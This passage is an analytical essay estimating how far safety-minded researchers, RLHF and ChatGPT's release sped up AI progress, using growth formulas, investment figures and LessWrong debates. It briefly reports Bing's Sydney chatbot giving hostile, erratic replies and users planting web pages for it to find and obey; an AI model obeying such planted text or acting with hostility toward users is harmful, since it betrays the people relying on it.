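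A simple formula reproduces these numbers. Let the speed of progress depend on the number of researchers, *L*, raised to some power *a* below 1:

*speed = k × L^a*

If *a* is 0.3, then 10% more researchers multiply the speed of progress by 1.1^0.3, or about 1.03. Doubling the field would raise the speed by only 23%. If safety researchers, a tenth of the field, contributed as much to capabilities as everyone else, they would speed up progress by about 3%. The speedup would be below 1% only if the average safety researcher contributed less than about 30% as much as the average capabilities researcher. That is plausible for someone who studies how to detect deception, but much less plausible for someone who trains large models to follow instructions.

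Speeding up a field by 1% for a year saves just under four days, and a 3% speed-up saves about eleven. In a field of 1,000 equally productive researchers, adding one more increases the speed by 0.03%, which saves less than three hours a year. Christiano's guess about his own effect is roughly ten times as large.

Another LessWrong commenter guessed that if 20% of capabilities researchers left for alignment, AI would arrive 5–10% later, and the formula gives 6.5%. This agreement only weakly supports the formula, because the commenter reasoned from the same two considerations, diminishing returns and the importance of computing. He also put the effect of one bright doctoral student leaving the field at "about zero". Someone replied that most people's expected effect on any large problem is about zero, including their effect on solving alignment, so a student still has to compare the two effects.

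### What determines the exponent

Two things keep the exponent *a* below 1. AI research needs computing as well as people, and people who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. If *w* is the weight of labour in research and *c* is a crowding factor, equal to 1 when nobody duplicates anything, then

*a = w × c*

Economists can estimate *w* from company budgets, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). A company that spends its research money well gets as much from the last dollar it spends on people as from the last dollar it spends on computing. If wages are a third of the budget, a 1% larger workforce costs a third of a percent of the budget and adds about a third of a percent to research effort. Labour's weight, *w*, therefore equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that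 researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training AI models, which puts *w* close to the 0.3 in the formula. They have no figures for the current split and ask AI companies to publish them.

Adding researchers helps most other sciences more than it helps AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending, and so gives labour a weight of 0.7. With that weight, 10% more researchers would raise research effort by 7%, more than twice the figure for AI.

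An exponent of 0.3 may still be too high for AI. It leaves almost no room for crowding. If crowding reduced the exponent to 0.2, 10% more researchers would add 1.9% to the speed instead of 3%. The exponent also covers only the search for better algorithms, and AI improves partly because companies train models with more computing. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training computing has grown four- to fivefold. On those figures, algorithms account for a little over 40% of the combined growth. A 3% faster search for algorithms would then speed up overall progress by only about 1.3%, unless the extra researchers also led companies to buy computing faster.

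The exponent also depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. More people might choose experiments carefully and get by with fewer of them, or they might run out of computing to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used a standard formula in which *C* is research computing:

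*effort = (w × L^r + (1 − w) × C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ*

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is high when people and computing can easily replace each other and zero when each is useless without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their main estimate was 2.58, which means that substitution is easy. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier becoming more expensive as frontier models grow, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

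The choice between the two results matters little for a small group of researchers, even though the results seem to conflict completely. The table shows what the formula gives for a company that starts with a labour weight of one third and gains researchers but no computing. The last column uses a σ of 0.1 because σ cannot be negative.

| Extra researchers | Rise in research effort, σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
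|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Twice as many | 30% | 26% | 4.6% |
| Ten times as many | 218% | 115% | 4.6% |

Adding 10% more people would have no effect only if σ were almost exactly zero. The dispute matters far more for forecasts in which AI systems multiply the supply of research labour.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their staff numbers included people who do no research, and they inferred many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted, though a ratio that was wrong but constant would not affect it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of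 its research and development computing going to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model.

Later work has not settled the matter. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this possibility out of its model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign people and computing to research teams and compare their progress. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

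### Inefficient research markets

The labour formula treats researchers as roughly interchangeable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the idea that others will soon do whatever one researcher leaves undone. It argues that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they felt little commercial pressure, so a method that seemed obvious to one group could go unused for years.

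Conjecture's example is *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the company, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models, knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Once it became public, AI developers trained models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable. Conjecture concluded that the gap had "drastically" slowed progress. An alignment researcher at DeepMind asked why anyone should believe that, and the post contains no estimate of the slowdown. The example supports the narrower claim that a simple idea that requires few resources can have a long replacement delay. It also shows the value of keeping quiet, which some people recommend to safety-minded researchers who find a way to make AI more capable.

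In the discussion where he gave his estimate for groups, Christiano described a larger inefficiency, which is that AI researchers persistently overrate clever ideas compared with simply paying for larger models. He thought that safety-minded people, to the extent they had accelerated AI, had done so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner than others would have, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. A few people who correct an error shared by the whole field can have an effect far out of proportion to their number, so the labour formula is a poor guide to such cases. The people Christiano described were also deliberately attempting a large advance in capabilities, so their example provides little evidence about the side effects of ordinary safety research.

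How much the researchers sped up AI depends on when someone else would have tried the same thing. In the comments on its post, Conjecture doubted that the field would have turned to large general-purpose language models by default. It thought researchers might have spent years on other approaches, such as dividing problems among smaller specialised systems. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the speedup could plausibly be anything from months to many years.

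### Whether an early gain grows

Conjecture also argued that small gains matter more when they come early. It wrote that progress often looks exponential for a long time, so raising the curve slightly now has large consequences later. It illustrated this with a graph of two curves that start close together and move apart. The higher curve reaches a lethal level of AI much sooner.

The mathematics of exponential growth does not support this. Suppose that some measure of AI ability starts at *A₀* and multiplies by *G* each year, and that a discovery raises it once by a proportion *d*. After *t* years the level is

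*(1 + d) × A₀ × G^t = A₀ × G^(t + s), where s = ln(1 + d) / ln(G)*

The discovery therefore makes every later level of ability arrive earlier by the same amount of time, *s*. If ability triples each year, a 5% gain makes *s* 0.044 years, or about 16 days. The gap in ability between the curves keeps widening, but the gap in time stays at 16 days whether the dangerous level is two years away or twenty. The DeepMind researcher pointed out that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph amounted to skipping between a third and a half of the time left until catastrophe.

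A defender of the post replied that if a discovery adds $2 billion to investment in AI, and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will have added far more than $2 billion after ten years, whereas the same discovery made ten years later adds only $2 billion. This is true if the discovery adds a fixed sum. If total investment starts at $10 billion and grows at the same rate, an extra $2 billion puts it a year ahead of schedule. Ten years later the total is $62 billion, and an extra $2 billion puts it only two months ahead. But a better algorithm usually gives a proportional gain. If it cuts the computing needed for a task by 5%, it does so for large and small models alike, so it moves progress forward by the same amount of time whenever it is discovered.

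An early gain can become more important over time if it raises the growth rate, for example by attracting more investment. If growth became 1% faster permanently, the field would get nearly four days further ahead each year, or about five weeks over a decade. Economists' models usually predict that a permanent increase in the number of researchers raises the growth rate only temporarily, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In their rough calculations, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. With those figures, if a field always had 10% more researchers than it otherwise would, and so about 3% more research effort, its algorithms would get about ten days ahead, and that lead would then stay constant.

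Conjecture's view would be right if each advance made the next one come faster despite the growing difficulty, which could happen once AI systems do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this acceleration would require a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

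A researcher at AI Impacts described the group's attempt to learn from history whether a large advance affects the pace of later ones. The group compared two simple models. In the first, an underlying trend depends only on time and each new technology lands a little above or below it, so a large advance is luck and does not bring later milestones forward. In the second, advances come at random moments and each multiplies the existing level by a random amount, so a large advance makes later milestones arrive sooner. The group looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and concluded that a large one did not change the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which favours the second model and fits the constant shift.

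The evidence is thin. The work was unpublished and very preliminary, the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had done no rigorous statistics. The sentence describing the test also seems to contain an error, because its literal meaning counts against the conclusion. Most of the trends were still exponential, so they are weak evidence about a technology whose growth is starting to level off. The group did not examine the possibility that the stock of advances is limited, so that a large advance leaves less to discover. The researcher thought this was closer to the truth than either of the models they had compared, and still guessed that faster progress now leads to slower progress later.

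## How an advance in AI brings in investment

The labour formula covers only what researchers add to algorithms. Critics of RLHF worry more about a longer route, in which a research result makes a usable product possible, the product attracts public attention, and rivals respond. Investors and companies then put in more money, which pays for computing and staff, and dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Each step needs its own evidence, because the effects multiply. If a method accounts for half of a product's success, and the product for a tenth of the money that came in afterwards, the method accounts for a twentieth of that money.

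The most debated case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Two months later Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged Christiano about it in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (Habryka was the critic in the dispute over how replaceable RLHF was.) He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. They disagreed about nearly every step by which RLHF might have led to more investment.

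### From a method to a product

Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As Habryka remembered it, Christiano had thought this unlikely, because people who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on the method if it were so valuable. Habryka said he might be misremembering. After ChatGPT's success, he wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between it and GPT-3.

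OpenAI had sold developers access to two intermediate models that allow a closer comparison, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both were versions of GPT-3.5, a stronger model than GPT-3, so Habryka's comparison mixed the effect of RLHF with that of starting from a better model. OpenAI trained 002 to imitate the model-written answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained 003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF.

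Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which 003 was better, but only modestly. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, and thought the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. Another commenter had run some small Turing tests on 002 and found its conversation unimpressive, then noticed on the day ChatGPT was released that it was much better at dialogue.

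We can't tell from these impressions how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, and 002 had already learned from human ratings, though by a simpler method. A small gap between them would suggest that the reinforcement learning step added little on ordinary tasks, but it wouldn't show that a chatbot trained without any human ratings could have succeeded. ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations, which one commenter attributed to a larger memory for text and not to RLHF.

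Several commenters credited the boom mostly to the free and convenient chat page. One guessed that a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompting would have excited journalists and investors just as much. Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional people, had impressed its users with what looked like those methods, although nobody in the discussion knew whether the company also used RLHF. The commenters' explanation also fits Altman's account that developers had the underlying model for ten months without building a popular chatbot. If this explanation is right, a decision about packaging started the boom, and the alignment researchers who developed RLHF bear less responsibility for it.

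Habryka doubted that imitation would have worked as well. He thought RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over what the model said, especially in keeping it from saying offensive things, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were far weaker.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, known by its internal name Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and users soon published hostile and erratic replies from it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka accepted the guess, called the result "economically unviable", and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried more imitation training instead, Sydney would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT.

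Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA had not done, even though OpenAI and Google had trained them without full RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users tried to plant pages for it to find and obey, an attack ChatGPT did not then face. So even if Gwern guessed correctly, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in at least three ways.

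The episode does support a narrower claim, suggested by one participant, that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent its worst ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely by its worst answers. That would explain how 002 and 003 could look similar on standard tests while RLHF still mattered commercially. But Microsoft released Sydney to the public despite its faults, so a chatbot did not have to be well behaved to enter the competition with Google.

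The commercial effect also depends on who else would have used RLHF. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have built it, or something equally good, without Christiano's work. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also had safety motives and might have dropped the project if someone had argued hard enough that it would speed up commercial use. He said he would find it more persuasive if organisations with no connection to Christiano had RLHF teams.

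### Attention and the response of rivals

ChatGPT clearly drew attention. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. That would make it the fastest-growing consumer application on record. Habryka hadn't expected growth that fast and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, which would turn an estimate of $10 billion into about $15 billion.

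Some of the attention went to the dangers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a study of financial news, notes that coverage of AI risks rose sharply after late 2022. A commenter on Christiano's post had expected something like this, and thought a series of disruptive products might make ordinary people more willing to support regulation. Christiano later wrote that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm and might even be good. He thought the lost time mattered little because people were doing so little to reduce the risk in a typical week of 2018.

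Habryka's larger concern was that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He thought both companies were less careful than the independent laboratories that had been leading the field, and expected regulation to be much harder once both had committed to AI. Someone objected that very large companies often favour rules whose costs they can bear and smaller competitors cannot. Neither side had evidence about what Google would have done if ChatGPT had not appeared, or if someone else had released a similar product six months later.

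A rival's quick response can also give the false impression that a new model sped up the rival's research. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used performance index, and Google also released new models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, mentions speculation that American companies keep trained models in reserve to respond to rivals' releases, but says no public evidence confirms it. No company can develop a frontier model in a few days, so Kimi K3 could at most have changed when Anthropic released Opus 5. An earlier release speeds up later research only if the extra revenue or pressure changes the company's plans.

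### Ten billion dollars and how many weeks

Christiano thought $10 billion far too high and asked Habryka how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023. About $100 billion of this would go to start-ups and other new organisations, and $100–400 billion would be spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He then guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products succeed:

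*part that varies with products = total investment × 50% × 50%*

This gave a range of $50–125 billion. To have brought in $10 billion, ChatGPT had to account for 20% of the lower figure or 8% of the higher one. Habryka found those shares plausible for by far the biggest AI product in years, and said that even 40% would not be crazy. He thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mattered more for investment than ChatGPT did.

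One commenter tried to check the total by estimating how many people the money would employ. If a large technology company put $50 billion into AI, paid its staff $300,000 each and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, it would need to hire about 55,000 people in a year. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the large companies together was more realistic. A smaller total helps Christiano's side by making a $10 billion effect harder to believe, but it also makes that effect a larger proportional increase if the $10 billion figure is right.

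Christiano was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by 2–5% once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining it. He guessed that a rise of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. As a rough check, if investment doubles each year, the formula for a one-time gain puts it a week and a half ahead of schedule after a lasting rise of 2%, and a little under four weeks ahead after a rise of 5%. AI would gain less time than that, because progress also depends on ideas and experienced people that more money can't immediately provide.

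For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, including effects other than investment, Christiano put the acceleration at one to four weeks. He said that he had not thought about it much. Habryka's figure was 8–16 weeks, for three reasons:

- He expected much of the new money to go to developers aiming directly at AGI, and guessed that it would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment.
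- He saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to race dynamics, which raised the average.
- He thought extra investment would probably attract further investment.

Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks, so the rest of Habryka's estimate must come mostly from the race and from investment attracting more investment, the parts for which he had the least evidence. He also worried about new competitors apart from any weeks lost to them.

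Christiano preferred to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long, which makes his estimate easier to compare with Habryka's. He had said that GPT-4 would probably have drawn people's attention to AI if ChatGPT had not, and GPT-4 came out 15 weeks later. If none of the boom would have started until then, and every later investment and discovery would also have come 15 weeks later, then ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 15 weeks, close to the top of Habryka's range. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that most progress did not depend on the boom, which is reasonable for the models that companies were already training in 2022. Habryka could still be right about the total effect if ChatGPT brought in competitors who would otherwise never have entered.

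### What investors and companies went on to spend

Later figures provide a check on parts of these guesses. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), measures investment in AI companies worldwide. *Private investment* covers venture capital and similar funding. *Corporate investment* adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

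| Year | Private investment ($ billion) | All corporate investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

Habryka's figure of $100 billion for start-ups in 2023 was very close to total private investment. His guess about how much investment varies from year to year was also fairly accurate, since corporate investment changed by between 21% and 130% annually. The series leaves out what Google or Microsoft spent on their own AI work, so it can't confirm his overall total. It also counts acquisitions, which partly move existing companies to new owners. It omits Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

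In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, private investment fell by 8% and corporate investment by 21%. Investment had been falling since 2021 and might have fallen further without ChatGPT, so comparing the years before and after its release is not a reliable way to measure its effect. The later increase is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT. By 2025 private investment was three times its 2022 level, but by then investors had also seen GPT-4, its successors, and companies with rapidly growing sales. By early 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $19 billion. Some of the growth in investment might have occurred whichever company had released the first popular chatbot.

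Private investment in AI has also become very concentrated. Generative AI companies, whose models produce text, images and the like, received $170.9 billion in 2025, nearly half of the total. Stanford HAI reports that this was an increase of more than 200%, but the previous edition of its report, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), put the 2024 figure at $33.9 billion, which would make the increase about 400%.

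Large companies spend even more on *capital expenditure*, which here means mainly data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's running tally, puts spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier and also 84% of their total for 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October the planned total had risen to $720–740 billion.

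At that rate the four companies spend $10 billion in about five days. Whether that makes Habryka's estimate small depends on how ChatGPT's effect on spending has developed. If ChatGPT added a fixed $10 billion, later spending has far exceeded it. If it raised spending by 2–5% every year since, it would account for $15–37 billion of this year's capital expenditure. The spending totals are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which is true. Capital expenditure also pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and social media, although most of the recent growth is for AI.

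### What share prices can show

To isolate the effect of a single event, researchers often look at share prices in the days around it, when less else has had time to change. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) sorted companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. A portfolio that held shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The effect was stronger for companies with more data.

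The short window makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the gain, but the gain is in the value of companies that might use AI. A law firm or a software company can become more valuable because AI may lower its staff costs, even if no more money goes to AI developers. The study therefore supports the claim that an AI product can attract investors' attention, but leaves open whether that attention leads to more money for research.

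Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 allows a cleaner comparison, because it came suddenly and affected companies in Italy but not in neighbouring countries. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a survey of generative AI's economic effects, describes a study by Bertomeu and colleagues that compared Italian shares with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian shares did worse by 1.3% over three days, 1.8% over five days and 1.4% over seven. Like the American result, this measures the value of access to the product, not how much capital Italian investors moved into or out of AI.

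Other studies find that investors were selective. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes one in which share prices hardly moved when companies mentioned ChatGPT in official filings, and another in which only companies with substantial AI investments earned significant returns. AI-related cryptocurrencies did rise after ChatGPT's launch, which may be a sign of enthusiasm, but buying an existing token from another speculator doesn't fund research.

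AI releases other than ChatGPT have also moved share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the days around these releases, shares that had recently moved most closely with AI use did better than other shares. The paper's list of events includes DeepSeek's R1 twice, once for its release and once for the day a week later when American investors reacted. Because the second date was chosen by looking at the market, a price movement on that day is less surprising.

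Higher share prices can make it easier for a company to raise money, but they don't force it to spend, and companies can keep spending when prices fall. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the four large spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after their October 2026 results, as investors became alarmed by the cost of AI. Google, Meta and Amazon together had paid out $45.2 billion more than they took in that quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Their spending plans for the year hardly changed.

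### DeepSeek and the price of AI

Research that makes AI cheaper could reduce spending, because developers would need fewer chips to get the same result. It could also increase spending, if lower prices create enough new uses to raise total demand for chips. Economists call the second outcome the *Jevons paradox*, after a nineteenth-century argument that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. If a model needs a tenth of the computing for each task, people must give it more than ten times as many tasks before demand for computing rises.

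The release of R1 in January 2025 looked like a test of how an advance in AI affects investment. The model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for an amount of output that cost $60 from OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model, plus roughly $294,000 on the reinforcement learning stage. Outside estimates put the cost of computing for GPT-4 at $79 million. Taboga cautions that DeepSeek's figures are mostly self-reported and leave out earlier research and experiments, and that later analysts doubted them.

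Investors at first expected cheaper AI to reduce demand for chips. Between 24 and 27 January, as people tried R1 and analyses circulated, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by 17% and an index of semiconductor companies fell by 9%, while the American market as a whole fell by only 1.5%. Taboga declines to attribute these falls to R1, because companies were also reporting their earnings that week. The pattern still suggests that investors were worried about chip demand. When Kimi K3 came out 18 months later at roughly frontier prices, Nvidia fell by only 4.6%, while the Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold competing models, fell by 35% and 17%.

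Demand for chips did not fall after R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American developers' share of this traffic fell from 64% to 23%, but use of their closed models still grew almost fortyfold. More Chinese developers released open models, which anyone can download and run, and so did OpenAI and Nvidia.

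Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, and the figures are consistent with that but do not prove it. Spending was already rising quickly before R1, and newer models were using far more tokens per task for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek's prices. Chip sales nearly doubled in a year, but they might have grown even more without R1. OpenRouter is also only one marketplace, and it was becoming more popular.

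Investment announced soon after an advance in AI may have had other causes. On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. A project of that size takes more than a day to plan, so R1 did not cause it. In March, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. R1's success may have influenced that decision, but the date alone is not evidence that it did.

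The episode shows that companies still planned to spend more after the price of AI fell dramatically. That counts against the hope that a safety-minded researcher who makes models more efficient will at least reduce spending on chips. Even if efficiency had reduced spending, AI could still have advanced faster, because each dollar would have bought more capability.

### From money to earlier capabilities

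Some of the new money reaches frontier developers. Stanford HAI counted $143.2 billion of private investment in 2025, about 42% of the total, in a category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. OpenAI's reported spending on computing rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. However, OpenAI spent roughly half of its 2025 total on running models for customers, which earns revenue for later research but doesn't directly improve the next model.

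Companies may also receive money faster than they can use it. Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. When chips and power are scarce, part of any extra investment pushes up prices or has to wait for supply. A change in which developers get the chips can then matter as much as a change in the total, for example if the buyers are the AGI developers that worried Habryka.

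The evidence on hiring is weaker. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that when a European country had more venture capital in one year, its AI hiring index tended to be higher the next, after adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. The result was only just statistically significant, and it did not hold without those adjustments or in a comparison by industry. Even a solid link would not show that the new hires worked on frontier models or that investment caused the hiring, since optimism about AI might have increased both.

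Nobody has measured the final step, which is how much sooner extra computing and staff lead to dangerous capabilities. Christiano and Habryka both relied on judgement, and their estimates for the same product range from one to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought a dollar spent directly on AGI might speed it up ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications, though he called this a random guess with huge uncertainty. If he is right, the total investment ChatGPT added to AI matters less than how much of it went to the few companies trying to build AGI.

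## Whether safety-minded researchers raise total spending on AI

People who feared AGI helped start three of the leading companies trying to build it. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes a LessWrong comment that he credits to Habryka and a colleague, Ben Pace. They thought the alignment field and the communities around it had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had considerably changed when AGI would arrive.

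If they are right, safety-minded people may have increased the total amount of money that goes into AI. Their involvement could affect spending in three ways:

- *Displacement*: they fill jobs or provide money that others would have filled or provided. Total spending stays the same.
- *Creation*: they bring in money that would otherwise have gone to something other than AI. Total spending rises, and no later fall cancels the rise.
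- *Timing*: they bring forward money that AI would have attracted anyway. Spending reaches each level sooner than it would have.

These effects differ in what would have happened if a company's safety-minded founders and funders had stayed out of AI. Under displacement, another group would have raised similar money within months. Under creation, nobody would have, and investors would have put their money into something else. Under timing, another group would have raised it a few years later.

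Annual spending figures can't separate creation from timing while spending is growing quickly. Suppose spending doubles every year, and safety-minded people have moved the whole path forward by *d* years. Then in any given year

*actual spending = 2^d × what spending would have been*

If AI spending doubles every year, bringing it forward by one month makes each year's spending 6% higher, six months makes it 41% higher, and two years quadruples it. Anyone looking at a single year would mistake this change in timing for a great deal of new money created by safety-minded people. The two effects can be told apart only when growth levels off, because the increase then fades if it came from timing and remains if the money was new. AI spending has not levelled off, so the best available evidence is the history of particular companies.

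### The first funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

*A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, a short Ben's Bites item about a *New York Times* history, describes many of the three companies' backers as people who feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when AGI was still a fringe subject. Hassabis and Legg met potential backers through MIRI's conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety work, later bought about 1% of the company. DeepMind lost a lot of money, and its owners sold it to Google in 2014.

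DeepMind is probably the best example of safety-minded researchers creating new spending on AI, because few ordinary investors wanted to pay for AGI research when it was founded. In 2009 Nvidia turned down a request from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for a single free graphics processor. But the early investments in DeepMind were small, and most of its money came from Google after Google bought it. Google had its own neural-network team, Google Brain, which might have received the same money if DeepMind had not existed. Nobody has shown what Google would have done in that case, so DeepMind's effect on total spending is unknown.

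Concern about DeepMind helped produce OpenAI. Elon Musk attended a conference on AI safety in 2015, and by the end of that year he and Sam Altman, who did not trust Google to control AGI, had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Its backers promised up to $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, its best-known safety-minded funder, came later. *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million over three years, which gave the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this broader partnership. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because OpenAI had other significant funding.

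The foundation also disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced this grant, so the grant did not create OpenAI, although critics sometimes blame it for doing so. In the discussion under *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". It is harder to say how much less OpenAI would have achieved without it. The commenter thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have set up its for-profit company and sought investors before 2019. Its original donors might also have given more. If the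 commenter is right about investors, the grant may have delayed commercial money instead of attracting it.

Another participant was less sure that investors would have come. OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 because it had impressive results to show, and with less money it might have given up on an approach one experiment too early. He compared its research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance that each ball is a winner. On those made-up numbers, a $30 million grant gives an organisation with no other money a 26% chance of drawing at least one winner. If the organisation already has $100 million, the grant raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it can draw on the $1 billion that donors had promised, the grant makes almost no difference.

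The other side replied that investors do not need to see a major success before funding a company. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI research company, recalled that it kept raising money with a good story and smaller milestones. This makes it more likely that OpenAI would have survived without a major success, though perhaps with a lower valuation. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have collected the rest of the promised $1 billion, especially after Musk left in 2018.

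Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI may have mattered more for recruitment than for funding. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the amount was not meaningful to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In a later debate, one participant guessed that people with safety motives who worked at OpenAI had brought AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money had a tiny effect by comparison. He also pointed out that most of those people would have worked there without the grant.

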